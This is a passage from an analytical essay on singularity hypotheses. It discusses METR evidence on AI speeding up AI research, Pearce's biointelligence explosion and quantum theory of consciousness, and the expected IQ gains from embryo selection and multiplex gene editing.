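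This is a good reason not to take a 27-hour horizon as a description of ordinary office work, but it is a weaker objection to the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would reach the benchmark's present level in 18 months. Naam replies that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will be much longer than 18 months, but four months is a short period to judge from.

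The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog, replied that he was agnostic about an intelligence explosion and expected AI to look "godlike" by 2040 even without one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) also doubts whether discussions of AI safety should center on whether one will occur. He may be right about safety, but the question matters for the singularity hypotheses because without a runaway there may be no sudden break.

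### A speed-up or a runaway

A one-off speed-up moves progress from one steady pace to a faster one, while in a runaway each gain increases the pace again. On Epoch AI's index, equal steps correspond roughly to equal multiplications of computing power, so a straight line already represents exponential growth. A one-off speed-up makes that line steeper, and a runaway makes it curve upward.

One year of data is not enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a steady faster pace or a continuing acceleration. METR's data imply a recent trend of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, up from about 15. As a simplified example, suppose a company's models gained exactly 29 points in the year after October 2025. That gain could come from a single 14-point jump on top of the old pace, a switch to a steady 29 points a year, or a pace that starts at 15 points a year and grows by a factor of 3.3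 every year.

| Months after October 2025 | Early jump, then the old pace | Steady faster pace | Pace that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21.5 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 18 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 63 |
| 24 | 44 | 58 | 125 |

The scores during the year help somewhat, and METR used them to argue against a jump alone. But a steady faster pace and a rising one differ by only about four points at the halfway mark. That gap is hard to detect because a company releases few models in a year, and dprkay noticed that two apparent versions of the same model differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points. The difference would be obvious by the end of the second year, but a runaway would be well under way by then.

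Tom Davidson, who had earlier tried to estimate the loop's strength with Daniel Eth, examines the loop's parts separately in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable AI supplies more research labor, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. For a runaway, the whole loop has to be strong enough to accelerate even with a fixed supply of computing power.

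Davidson thinks METR's report shows that the link from capability to labor is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in useful labor. He is less impressed by the evidence on the link from labor to total effort. Progress has doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. But a shortage could appear later, and some algorithms may be useful only in larger training runs, which a fixed supply of computing power would not allow.

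He sees a trade-off in the last link, from research effort back to capability, and it also answers part of nostalgebraist's objection. Anyone who doubts that AI labor caused the faster progress needs another explanation, such as reinforcement learning making progress easier. If so, research effort yields more than people had thought, which also strengthens the loop. This argument holds only if progress stays easier, because a single good idea that raises scores for two years and then stops helping would not make the next idea easier to find.

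Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, and that a runaway afterward is moderately more likely but "far from inevitable". That seems about right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's details about bottlenecks, among other things. There is fairly good public evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, and weaker evidence that AI was the main cause. The evidence doesn't yet show whether this is a lasting faster pace or the start of a runaway. An experiment that held computing power fixed while stronger and stronger AI systems did the research would help more than another year of benchmark scores.

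### From capability to a break in history

A singularity requires a turning point in human history, so a runaway in AI research would not by itself qualify. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, limited more by how slowly people and organizations change the way they work than by what AI can do. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

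A hospital that gets a much better diagnostic system still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A cleverer system can shorten some of this work, but it can't make patients recover faster in a trial or give a regulator years of experience with it. If most of the economy is like this, the index could curve sharply upward while daily life changed over decades. Change would accelerate without a discontinuity, at least for a while. To defend against the risks of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient instead of restricting who can have the technology.

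The argument is strongest where AI needs somebody's permission or cooperation. It is weaker for AI companies, which run their own laboratories and can reorganize them around each new model within months. Slow adoption also gives little protection against someone who uses AI to attack computer systems, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for institutions to adopt anything. Competition also puts pressure on slow organizations, as Vinge argued, because a firm that takes ten years to change may lose its customers to one that takes two.

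## Pearce's biointelligence explosion, 2012

*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes recursive self-improvement in humans, whereas the usual account has an AI system helping to design its successor. People would use software to redesign their own genes and brains, become more intelligent, and then use that intelligence to plan the next redesign. Pearce argues that biological humans could undergo their own intelligence explosion in this way, and that digital computers could never fully match the result. He is a British philosopher and transhumanist best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), which argues for using biotechnology to abolish suffering. His 2012 chapter opens the part on posthuman superintelligence in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden and colleagues.

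### Changing children and changing adults

Pearce begins with reproduction. Parents would screen embryos for the gene variants they want, then add gene therapy and enhancement, and eventually design the fertilized egg. He expects this to raise happiness as well as intelligence, since few parents would choose a gloomy child. More intelligent children would grow up to design their own children better, so this is a loop of self-improvement. But he thinks the gains would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", so the change would be momentous but "not a Biosingularity".

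Generation time makes the biological route slow. Even with a steady gain of 10 percent per round, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 rounds, or 1,225 years if each round is a human generation of 25 years. The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, since the measurable gains from embryo selection are small and disputed.

The runaway therefore depends on editing people who are already alive. Biologists call this somatic editing, because it alters the cells of the body but not the eggs or sperm. Pearce calls the people who would do it "biohackers", and his loop runs roughly like this:

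1. A biohacker picks a change, such as better memory, and gives the relevant genetic data to a narrow AI program, meaning one built for a limited task.
2. The program simulates the edit. The biohacker adjusts it and runs the simulation again until the result looks good.
3. A gene-editing kit carries the new DNA into the biohacker's cells.
4. The biohacker, now more intelligent, designs the next edit and also helps to improve the software.

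Biohackers would start by changing single genes and work up to hundreds at a time. They would grow extra neurons from stem cells and reshape the skull to make room, since an adult's head no longer has to fit through a birth canal. Only a few of them would need to understand the three billion letters of human DNA, because the rest could use more user-friendly software. Pearce prefers genes to drugs because drugs wear off and their benefits don't accumulate. He also thinks designers could create kinds of brain that evolution never could, because they could skip intermediate forms that would fail to survive.

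Pearce predicts "an exponential growth of genomic rewrites", but the number of edits is a poor measure of intelligence because successive edits could bring smaller and smaller gains. In his undated slides *An Organic Singularity*, Pearce asks whether Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds for people who edit their own genes, but he leaves the question open. He has therefore described how people might improve themselves without showing that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers suspected that biology would set a limit.

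It is also unclear how much time editing adults' genes would save. Pearce mentions devices that will soon load new genes into up to 100,000 cells at a time. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so reaching all of them would take at least 860,000 loads, even if the device worked inside a living brain. Engineered viruses could reach many more cells at once, but the brain would still need time to change, and the person would need time to find out whether the change helped.

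Pearce admits that randomized trials of such edits in humans would take decades. If every edit had to wait for a trial, editing adults would be no faster than having children. But he says biohackers wouldn't wait, and wouldn't ask a government's permission to edit their genes, just as programmers don't ask a corporation's permission to use open-source software. He expects governments to try to stop them, and he expects accidents and "personal tragedies".

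Pearce defends the risk by pointing out that every act of sexual reproduction is also an unpoliced genetic experiment. That is true, but a child mostly inherits gene variants that have already worked in a living parent, which is not the case for a newly designed gene.

In 2012 Pearce expected that by the end of the next decade, genotyping and do-it-yourself kits for manipulating genes would both cost next to nothing. Genotyping is now cheap, but nobody sells a kit that lets customers safely rewrite the genes in their own brains. In a later web version of the essay, he called CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, a "gamechanger", though the page still includes his old sentence about gene editing requiring laborious techniques, which CRISPR has made out of date. CRISPR makes a chosen edit easier to carry out, but it doesn't help find an edit that would make an adult more intelligent,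 which the loop needs in order to start.

### One extra gene and its side effects

Pearce's own example shows how hard such an edit could be to find. The gene GRIN2B encodes NR2B, part of a receptor that brain cells use in learning. In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues reported giving mice extra copies of the gene and adjusting its regulation so that it would become more active as the mice aged. These "Doogie mice" learned better than ordinary mice but were also more sensitive to pain. Blocking the receptor reduces both pain and learning, so the benefit and the side effect seem to share a mechanism.

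Pearce imagines a biohacker who adds an extra NR2B gene and then tries to cancel its side effect by editing another gene, SCN9A, which regulates sensitivity to pain. One variant of SCN9A gives people a high pain threshold, and the biohacker inserts it into the nerve cells that carry pain signals from the body and face. The biohacker would have to get the strength of the edit right, because some SCN9A mutations abolish pain altogether, and people who can't feel pain may not notice a burn or a broken bone. The variant would also only weaken the signal on its way to the brain. It would not undo whatever the extra NR2B gene had done to the brain's response.

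That example involves one benefit, one side effect and one repair, but Pearce says that the factors to consider "soon snowball". A hundred edits make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations would probably do no harm, but somebody would have to find the harmful ones. Pearce relies on "heavy-duty computer software" for this.

Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, attacked this reliance in a response that follows the chapter in the book. He argues that biohackers would need to simulate a whole human being in a realistic world to know that an edit would produce a better person instead of "a buggier you". He calls such a simulator the "Everything Engine", and says that nobody has one and steady growth in computing speed won't produce it. In his view, Pearce's biological explosion must wait for a computational breakthrough about as large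 as the one the machine hypothesis needs, so Pearce has not avoided that hypothesis.

Nourbakhsh also draws on his own field, robotics. In the 1980s, roboticists tried to build intelligence in layers, testing each layer before adding the next. The second layer caused errors in the first, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the project. Ordinary engineering has similar problems. Toyota's engineers missed a rare fault in the Prius's brakes, even though it was their job to make sure the brakes worked, and a human being is vastly more complicated than a car. Nourbakhsh expects biohackers to end up spending all their time undoing the consequences of earlier edits. He also doesn't believe the tools would stay free, and imagines a company giving a discount to customers whose edited genomes make them praise a brand of root beer at parties.

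Nourbakhsh asks for more than the loop strictly needs. Doctors use many treatments that nobody can fully simulate, because they can test them on cells, on animals and then on a few patients. Biohackers could do the same, but each round of improvement would then take decades. So Pearce has to choose between a simulator that doesn't exist, slow trials, and untested edits that put each biohacker's brain at risk. Untested edits could produce an occasional genius, but they wouldn't reliably produce a long series of improvements, because a serious mistake removes the person who was supposed to design the next edit.

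### Full-spectrum superintelligence

On speed alone, software would win easily, and Pearce knows it. He accepts that programs run faster than genes change, and that people can copy, edit and test them cheaply. His case for biology is that faster computers would produce only part of a superintelligence. What he calls "full-spectrum superintelligence" has to meet six criteria, which he describes as provisional:

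1. It can bind scattered information into whole objects and run a unified simulation of the world around it.
2. It has a self, or something equivalent, to which the intelligence belongs.
3. It can take other minds' perspectives.
4. It can tell the important from the trivial.
5. It can explore and reason about many kinds of conscious experience, from dreams to whatever a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes.
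6. It has the logical, mathematical and pattern-matching ability that IQ tests measure.

Pearce thinks more computing power clearly improves only the last of these. He calls that ability "autistic" intelligence, which is unfair to autistic people, who have selves and feelings like anyone else. He thinks the other five depend on consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the system, and that digital computers are not conscious.

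A machine that outperformed every human scientist, general and novelist would be superintelligent in the sense used so far, but it would still fail Pearce's test if it felt nothing. To rule out a machine singularity, he has to show that a system without consciousness could not perform that well.

Pearce offers some evidence from brain damage. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia can't see motion. Both conditions are severely disabling, so unified perception is plainly useful. But the damage takes away the processing of information along with the experience, so these cases don't show which loss causes the disability.

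Pearce also argues that a machine without feelings could not understand people well enough to outwit them. He says that since it couldn't imagine their point of view, it would have to predict their behavior from the physics of their brains, which would take longer than the age of the universe. He leaves out an easier method, learning from large amounts of human behavior. He accepts that statistics can predict that a man will walk to his usual bus stop, but he underestimated how well machines would learn to predict people this way.

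Pearce's best argument is that experience is part of the world, so a mind that can't investigate it is missing something fundamental. He imagines a tribe of people blind from birth, one of whom takes a drug that produces visual experiences. The drug-taker insists that the experiences matter, but the others have no way to understand them. Pearce thinks a digital machine is in the same position as the others, with every kind of experience. This seems right if such machines really are unconscious. Still, a blind physicist can know more optics than any sighted person and can design a better telescope. Not knowing what an experience is like is a real gap in knowledge, but it need not make a person or machine less able to build a better successor.

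### The quantum account of a unified mind

Pearce argues from the binding problem that computers are not conscious. Different parts of the brain process the color, shape and motion of a passing bus, but a person sees one bus. Nobody knows how separate cells produce a single experience. A billion people do not become a single mind however much they talk to one another, and Pearce asks why billions of separate neurons should be any different. Even if each neuron had a tiny experience of its own, those experiences might not combine into one.

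Pearce looks for the answer in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states that physicists treat as a single state. He conjectures that the neurons handling the bus's color, shape and motion briefly enter a superposition, and that this single state *is* the experience of the bus. An ordinary computer keeps its ones and zeros separate, so he concludes that it can never have a unified experience, whatever program it runs. For the same reason, he thinks nobody will ever upload a mind to such a computer.

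The obvious difficulty is that contact with a warm, busy environment destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. Pearce reports an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that any large-scale superposition in the brain would be gone within 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the interval between firings is at least about five milliseconds, or 50 billion times as long. Most scientists who know the estimate would conclude that such quantum effects are irrelevant to thought.

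Pearce accepts that the superpositions have tiny lifetimes. He suggests that the brain passes through many billions of these states every second, like the frames of a film, and that signals from the senses select which states occur. In *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, another undated set of slides, he answers the objection that the brain is too hot by saying that the superpositions must exist, however briefly, if standard quantum mechanics is correct.

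That may well be true, but by the same reasoning, brief superpositions must also exist in a computer chip. Pearce replies that a chip works only because decoherence keeps its parts behaving classically. But decoherence is extremely fast in the brain too, so he needs independent evidence that the brain's superpositions correspond to what the person perceives. His frames also leave part of the original problem unsolved. A musical note lasts far longer than 10⁻¹³ seconds, so something would have to join billions of separate states into the experience of hearing it.

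Pearce predicts that sufficiently sensitive instruments will find superpositions that match the objects a person perceives, and he would accept a failure to find them as a refutation of his account. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection of his posts, he recalls trying to design an experiment on lab-grown "mini-brains" but finding the technicalities too daunting. Nobody has run the test. In 2012 he described his account as "not a mainstream view", which is still true.

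Functionalists reject the whole approach because they hold that a mental state depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, the person would go on describing the same experiences, and it is hard to say at which chip the experiences would disappear. Pearce replies that this argument assumes a chip could do everything relevant that a neuron does. He also denies being prejudiced in favor of carbon, since on his theory a classical computer made of carbon would be just as unconscious as one made of silicon.

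Other theories of consciousness give conflicting answers about whether today's machines are conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, a draft book, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few simple changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Dehaene holds the global workspace theory, in which many specialized processes work largely in isolation and information becomes conscious when the whole system can use it. The rival integrated information theory implies that some existing AI systems are already slightly conscious. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel argues that the workspace theory does not settle the question. Pearce could still be right that today's machines feel nothing, even if his quantum explanation is wrong.

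### How Pearce answers language models

Pearce's chapter used IBM's Watson, which had recently won a television quiz, as its example of a leading AI system. He wrote that a chart of progress in digital sentience would show "no progress whatsoever". Language models can now discuss grief, jokes and people's motives fluently. In his 2025 posts, Pearce says they "still blow my mind" and that he would trust ChatGPT or xAI's chatbot Grok over nearly any human on most subjects. He thinks AI can already talk about consciousness more intelligently than almost any conscious being. But he still calls the models "zombies", the philosophers' word for something that behaves as if it were conscious but isn't.

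Nothing a language model writes could refute Pearce's view or confirm that the model is conscious. Pearce expects an unconscious machine to write well about feelings, and the model learned from text by people who had feelings to describe. Progress since 2012 has therefore done little to settle the question of machine consciousness.

It has done more damage to his claims about ability. In 2012 he argued that human language depends on reading other minds, which in turn depends on the unified world-simulation that computers lack. Computers now use language very well, so either they have solved the binding problem or fluent language doesn't require solving it. Pearce has to choose the latter, which weakens his reasons for thinking that any other useful ability requires a solution.

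Pearce wrote in 2025 that anyone who expects AI to outperform humans at everything must show that unified consciousness makes no difference to general intelligence. That demand is fair if they claim certainty, but each new ability that machines acquire makes his own position harder to defend. By 2026 he had become very cautious about setting upper limits on what unconscious machines can do, citing the chess program Stockfish, which beats all humans.

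Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, still frames the future as a choice among co-evolution, fusion and replacement, and still prefers co-evolution, but his picture of the explosion has also changed. In the 2012 loop, people used narrow AI as a tool. In the later slides, full-spectrum superintelligence is the sum of "zombie" artificial superintelligence, brain chips and genetically rewritten minds. Pearce defines artificial superintelligence there as software that radically surpasses all humans at most or all intellectual tasks. If that software has to exist first, the machine hypothesis would be right about what caused the break, and the biohackers would be among those who benefited from it.

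Pearce's website includes text written by AI models. The 2025 posts reproduce replies from Grok, including one that praises the soundness of his plan to abolish suffering. The site also records a request for Anthropic's Claude to write a 2026 edition of the essay. Claude said its draft preserved "Pearce's voice" and added sections on gene editing, embryo screening and language models. Those sections are not evidence of Pearce's views on these subjects.

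### A civilization without involuntary suffering

Pearce values intelligence largely for what people could do with it. He blames much unhappiness on the "hedonic treadmill", in which mood drifts back to a personal set point after good or bad news. Evolution favored discontented animals because they kept striving. He predicts that posthumans will raise the set point genetically until nobody has to experience anything below "hedonic zero", the line between feeling good and feeling bad.

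Pearce wants to move the whole scale of feeling upward while keeping the information that pain carries, so that danger or failure would make a person feel less good instead of bad. He does not mean constant ecstasy, since a person who felt equally wonderful in a fire and in a warm bath would not live long. In his 2025 illustration, people today range from −10 to +10, while a future civilization might range from +70 to +100. That range is wider, so in principle it could carry at least as much information. He points to a few people who are naturally very cheerful and still function well. They are encouraging evidence for a higher set point, but not for life without pain, since they still feel pain when they touch a hot stove.

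Nourbakhsh objected that permanent happiness would become "the drudgery that is a fact of life". This overlooks the gradients in Pearce's proposal, since his posthumans would still have better and worse days. Nourbakhsh also noted that biohackers could program themselves for maximal happiness even if their new selves were mediocre and full of bugs. This is more troubling for Pearce's loop, because the person who receives an edit also helps to judge whether it worked. Someone whose mood rose with every edit might easily mistake the good mood for greater intelligence, as people sometimes do during mania.

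The end of suffering and the biointelligence explosion are also separate forecasts. People could raise everyone's set point for happiness without making anyone more intelligent, and biohackers could make themselves far more intelligent without reducing their capacity for misery. Pearce connects the two by saying that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and that happiness is usually one of them. But he concedes that wanting happiness for oneself is different from wanting it for everyone, so he also relies on the claim that a full-spectrum superintelligence would feel others' pain as its own and therefore become benevolent.

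Pearce also wants to include animals. At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, he proposed using gene editing and AI to turn predators into plant-eaters and to control animal populations through fertility instead of starvation. He acknowledges that people easily confuse his advocacy with his predictions, but says that a peaceful world running on gradients of bliss is both his hope and his best guess about the future.

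Pearce's timetable is much slower than the word "explosion" suggests. In 2012 he thought many religious and conservative people would refuse enhancement for themselves and their children, and that messy political compromise would probably be unavoidable "for centuries to come". By 2026 AI had made him wonder whether the technical work might take only decades, but he still feared social and political obstacles would prevent it.

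## Embryo selection and gene editing for intelligence

Pearce treated embryo screening as the slow first stage of his biointelligence explosion. Companies already sell it, and it is one of the few parts of the posthuman hypothesis for which anyone can calculate the gain in intelligence. Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos and must choose which to implant first. A company can read each embryo's DNA, predict how intelligent the resulting person would be, and leave the choice to the parents.

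### How a score predicts intelligence

Companies make the prediction with a polygenic score. Researchers first compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people who have taken a cognitive test, and estimate how much each extra copy of a common genetic variant raises or lowers the test result. To score an embryo, a company counts its copies of each variant (none, one or two), multiplies each count by the estimated effect, and adds the results. Thousands of variants contribute, and almost none of the common ones changes IQ by as much as a point.

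The usual measure of accuracy is the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation between people's scores and their test results. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) puts the best result for cognitive abilities at up to 11 percent. A newer commercial score explains 16.4 percent of the variance in a short reasoning test taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health database. Its developers keep the exact formula secret, so nobody else can check that figure.

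Even a polygenic score that explains 16 percent of the variance in IQ predicts an individual's IQ poorly. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and knowing someone's polygenic score reduces the uncertainty only to about 13.7 points.

Predicting differences among embryos is harder still, because embryos from one couple are siblings and differ only in which random half of each parent's DNA they inherit. If people chose partners at random, half of the genetic variance in a population would lie between families and half within them. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the standard deviation of siblings' scores would be about 71 percent of that of strangers' scores.

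A score can also be less accurate within families. Well-educated parents may pass on both helpful variants and a house full of books, so the variants' measured effect among strangers includes the effect of the books. Companies therefore need to test their scores on pairs of siblings, who grew up in the same home, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains. In UK Biobank, the correlation for the 16 percent score was 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 among siblings. Lin and colleagues found a larger drop in another group of families.

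### The expected gain

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, explains that the gain depends on the genetic variation among siblings and the score's accuracy among them. In symbols, the expected gain in IQ points from choosing the best of n embryos is:

gain = i(n) × 15 × r × √½

Here r is the correlation between score and intelligence, and 15 × r × √½ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings. The selection intensity i(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

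A polygenic score that explains 16 percent of the variance in IQ has a correlation of 0.4 with it, so the IQs predicted for sibling embryos have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would then gain 4.9 points over an average one, and choosing from ten would gain 6.5. But the 0.4 correlation comes from unrelated people. Using the correlation measured among siblings lowers the standard deviation to about 3.8 points and the gains to 4.4 and 5.8.

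A second correction has the opposite effect. The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and the results of people who take it twice correlate at about 0.61. This noise makes the polygenic score look less accurate than it is. Parents care about ability, not performance on one short test. Adjusting for the noise and adding data from American children raises r among siblings to about 0.45 and the spread to about 4.75 points. The adjustment is reasonable if the noise is unrelated to genes.

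All these figures apply only if the chosen embryo becomes a baby, which often doesn't happen. The last column below gives the figures if each transfer has a 50% chance of working and parents move on to the next-best embryo when one fails.

| Embryos | r = 0.4, no loss within families | Measured in siblings | Adjusted for test noise | Adjusted, half of transfers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
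| 5 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that a typical IVF cycle yields perhaps 10 to 20 eggs, of which a few become embryos ready for transfer. Many women who use IVF are in their late thirties or forties and get fewer. Three to five points is therefore a fair estimate of the gain for a couple with reasonable luck.

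Scores have improved quickly. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would have gained about 3 points, less than half of today's figure. The maximum was 9 points, for a score that captured everything common variants could explain. More recent estimates suggest that common and rarer variants together account for 33 to 40 percent of the variance in intelligence. A score that captured 40 percent would raise the gain to about 10 points, so better prediction can add only a few more points to a single round of selection.

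### What Nucleus claims

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, announced a set of models called Vitruvian in November 2026. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said that AI keeps getting smarter and that humanity now can too. He claimed a gain of up to 14 IQ points, according to *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), a report by the Catholic news site InfoVaticana.

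That is about twice what the formula gives for ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes the claim as a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, which suggests that Nucleus compared the best embryo with the worst. With a sibling spread of 4.65 points, that gap would be 14.3 points for ten embryos and 10.8 for five, a figure Nucleus has also used. The match could be a coincidence, but a gain of 14.3 points over the average of ten embryos is implausible, because the score would have to explain about 77 percent of the variance.

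If Nucleus did compare the best embryo with the worst, its arithmetic is correct but its advertising is misleading. Parents who skip the test get an embryo that is random with respect to intelligence. Compared with that random choice, the test adds about 7 points with ten embryos and 5.4 with five.

The computational biologist Lior Pachter objected to the 10.8 figure on other grounds. InfoVaticana reports that he pointed out that it assumes people don't choose partners of similar ability, when they do. Such choices put more of the genetic variance between families and less within them. The effect is probably modest. If partners' scores correlated at 0.2, for example, the spread among siblings would be about 11 percent smaller.

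In September the American advertising industry's self-regulator had already recommended that Nucleus change ads suggesting it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the recommendation also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye color, and that Nucleus will appeal. The regulator had reason to question the IQ claim, because if siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, the higher-scoring of two siblings would be the more intelligent one only about 64 percent of the time.

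### Repeated selection

The idea that selection could produce much larger changes comes mainly from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Shulman was then a research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, which announced the work in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). Shulman and Bostrom assumed a sibling spread of 7.5 points, which would require a score that explains half of the variance. Today's scores explain much less, and DNA probably cannot predict that much.

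| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, five generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, ten generations | under 130 |

Adding embryos to a single round of selection helps less and less, and going from 100 to 1,000 gains only 5.5 IQ points. Repeating the selection works much better because each round combines the DNA of the selected embryos in new ways. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection on its own might have a significant but probably not drastic effect over fifty years, and that very large changes would require eggs and sperm grown from stem cells.

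Their procedure, usually called iterated embryo selection, has four steps:

1. Make a batch of embryos, score them and keep the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and grow them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make a new batch of embryos.
4. Repeat, and implant an embryo only after the last round.

They thought each round might take six months or less, because nobody has to be born and grow up between rounds. Ten rounds would then take five years, compared with 250 years for ten human generations. At today's accuracy, selecting the best of ten embryos in every ordinary generation would take about 340 years to add 100 IQ points, which agrees with Pearce's guess of hundreds of years.

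Iterated selection could pack many generations of breeding into one step, with each generation taking only months. But the method would not improve from one batch of embryos to the next, because the same people would be using the same score throughout. A runaway would require the enhanced children to grow up and improve the method themselves, so each round of improvement would still take a couple of decades or more.

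The gains would also shrink with each round. Selection uses up the useful variation, and a score is least reliable for the embryos it ranks highest, because some rank high due to errors in the score. With embryos from a single couple, the later rounds would be repeated inbreeding, which brings out harmful recessive mutations. Laboratories could avoid this by starting with many unrelated couples. Each couple would then contribute only a small share of the final child's DNA, and the child's immediate genetic parents would be embryos that never developed.

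Iterated selection needs eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, a technology that does not yet exist for humans. In 2012 Katsuhiko Hayashi and Mitinori Saitou grew mouse eggs from stem cells, and the eggs produced healthy, fertile pups. Doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. In 2024 Saitou's group produced large numbers of early precursors of human eggs and sperm, but no mature ones. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University instead put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg whose own nucleus had been removed, then made it discard half of its chromosomes. They obtained 82 eggs. About 9 percent of those they fertilized developed to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also needs one donated egg for every egg it makes, so it would not supply the large batches that iterated selection requires.

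Nobody had made a usable human egg or sperm cell from stem cells by the end of 2025. Several companies are trying, mainly to treat infertility, and demand from infertile couples is large enough to fund the work even if nobody wants to use the cells for embryo selection.

### Editing many genes at once

Embryo selection can only choose among combinations of variants the parents already carry. Gene editing doesn't have this limit, but it requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can work without that knowledge, because it can rely on variants that have no effect themselves but are inherited along with ones that do. Editing those variants would do nothing, and for most variants in intelligence scores, nobody knows whether they are the cause.

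An editor would also have to change a lot of them. As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 variants of equal size, each carried on half of all chromosomes, account for 40 percent of the variance in intelligence. Each favorable copy then adds 0.13 IQ points compared with an unfavorable one. An editor would have to find about 27 places where both copies were unfavorable and change both at each place to match the 7.3 points from choosing the best of ten embryos.

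Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiment so far in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*. They targeted two sites: PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and a pair of nearly identical hemoglobin genes. Ordinary CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos are bad at repairing such cuts. Base editing instead nicks one strand and chemically converts a single letter. None of the 19 embryos injected with the editor as RNA got past the earliest stages, compared with 8 of the 25 injected with it as a protein.

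Among 77 cells from embryos that received the protein, 61 percent had the intended PCSK9 change in both copies, 23 percent had it in one copy and 16 percent in neither. Although that rate is good for a single edit, fewer than two cells in a million would have all 27 edits in both copies if each worked as well and independently of the others. Editing tools will improve, but they would need a success rate of about 97 percent per edit to fully edit even half the cells.

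The researchers checked nine embryos for mosaicism, in which some cells have a different edit from others, and found it in seven. As Undark explains, a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those cells doesn't guarantee that the rest of the embryo is sound. Editing before the first cell division may help. In some later experiments, the team found the change in every cell.

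The June version of the paper reported no large deletions. By the time *Nature* published the study on September 9, the team had found some, though far fewer than CRISPR causes. Dieter Egli, who led the work, says it is currently impossible to use the method safely to have a child, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, thinks editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. The evidence supports his view, though he has a commercial reason to prefer selection.

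### Companies and law

Three American start-ups announced or explored plans for gene-edited babies in 2025, and two have since closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work late that year and Manhattan Genomics followed in early 2026, because of money problems and a dispute between founders, according to a WIRED report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes the new company's aim as showing that the benefits of repairing disease genes outweigh the risks. The third company, Preventive, also says it is interested only in hereditary disease. A journalist told KQED that its founder, Lucas Harrington, has suggested editing could one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle.

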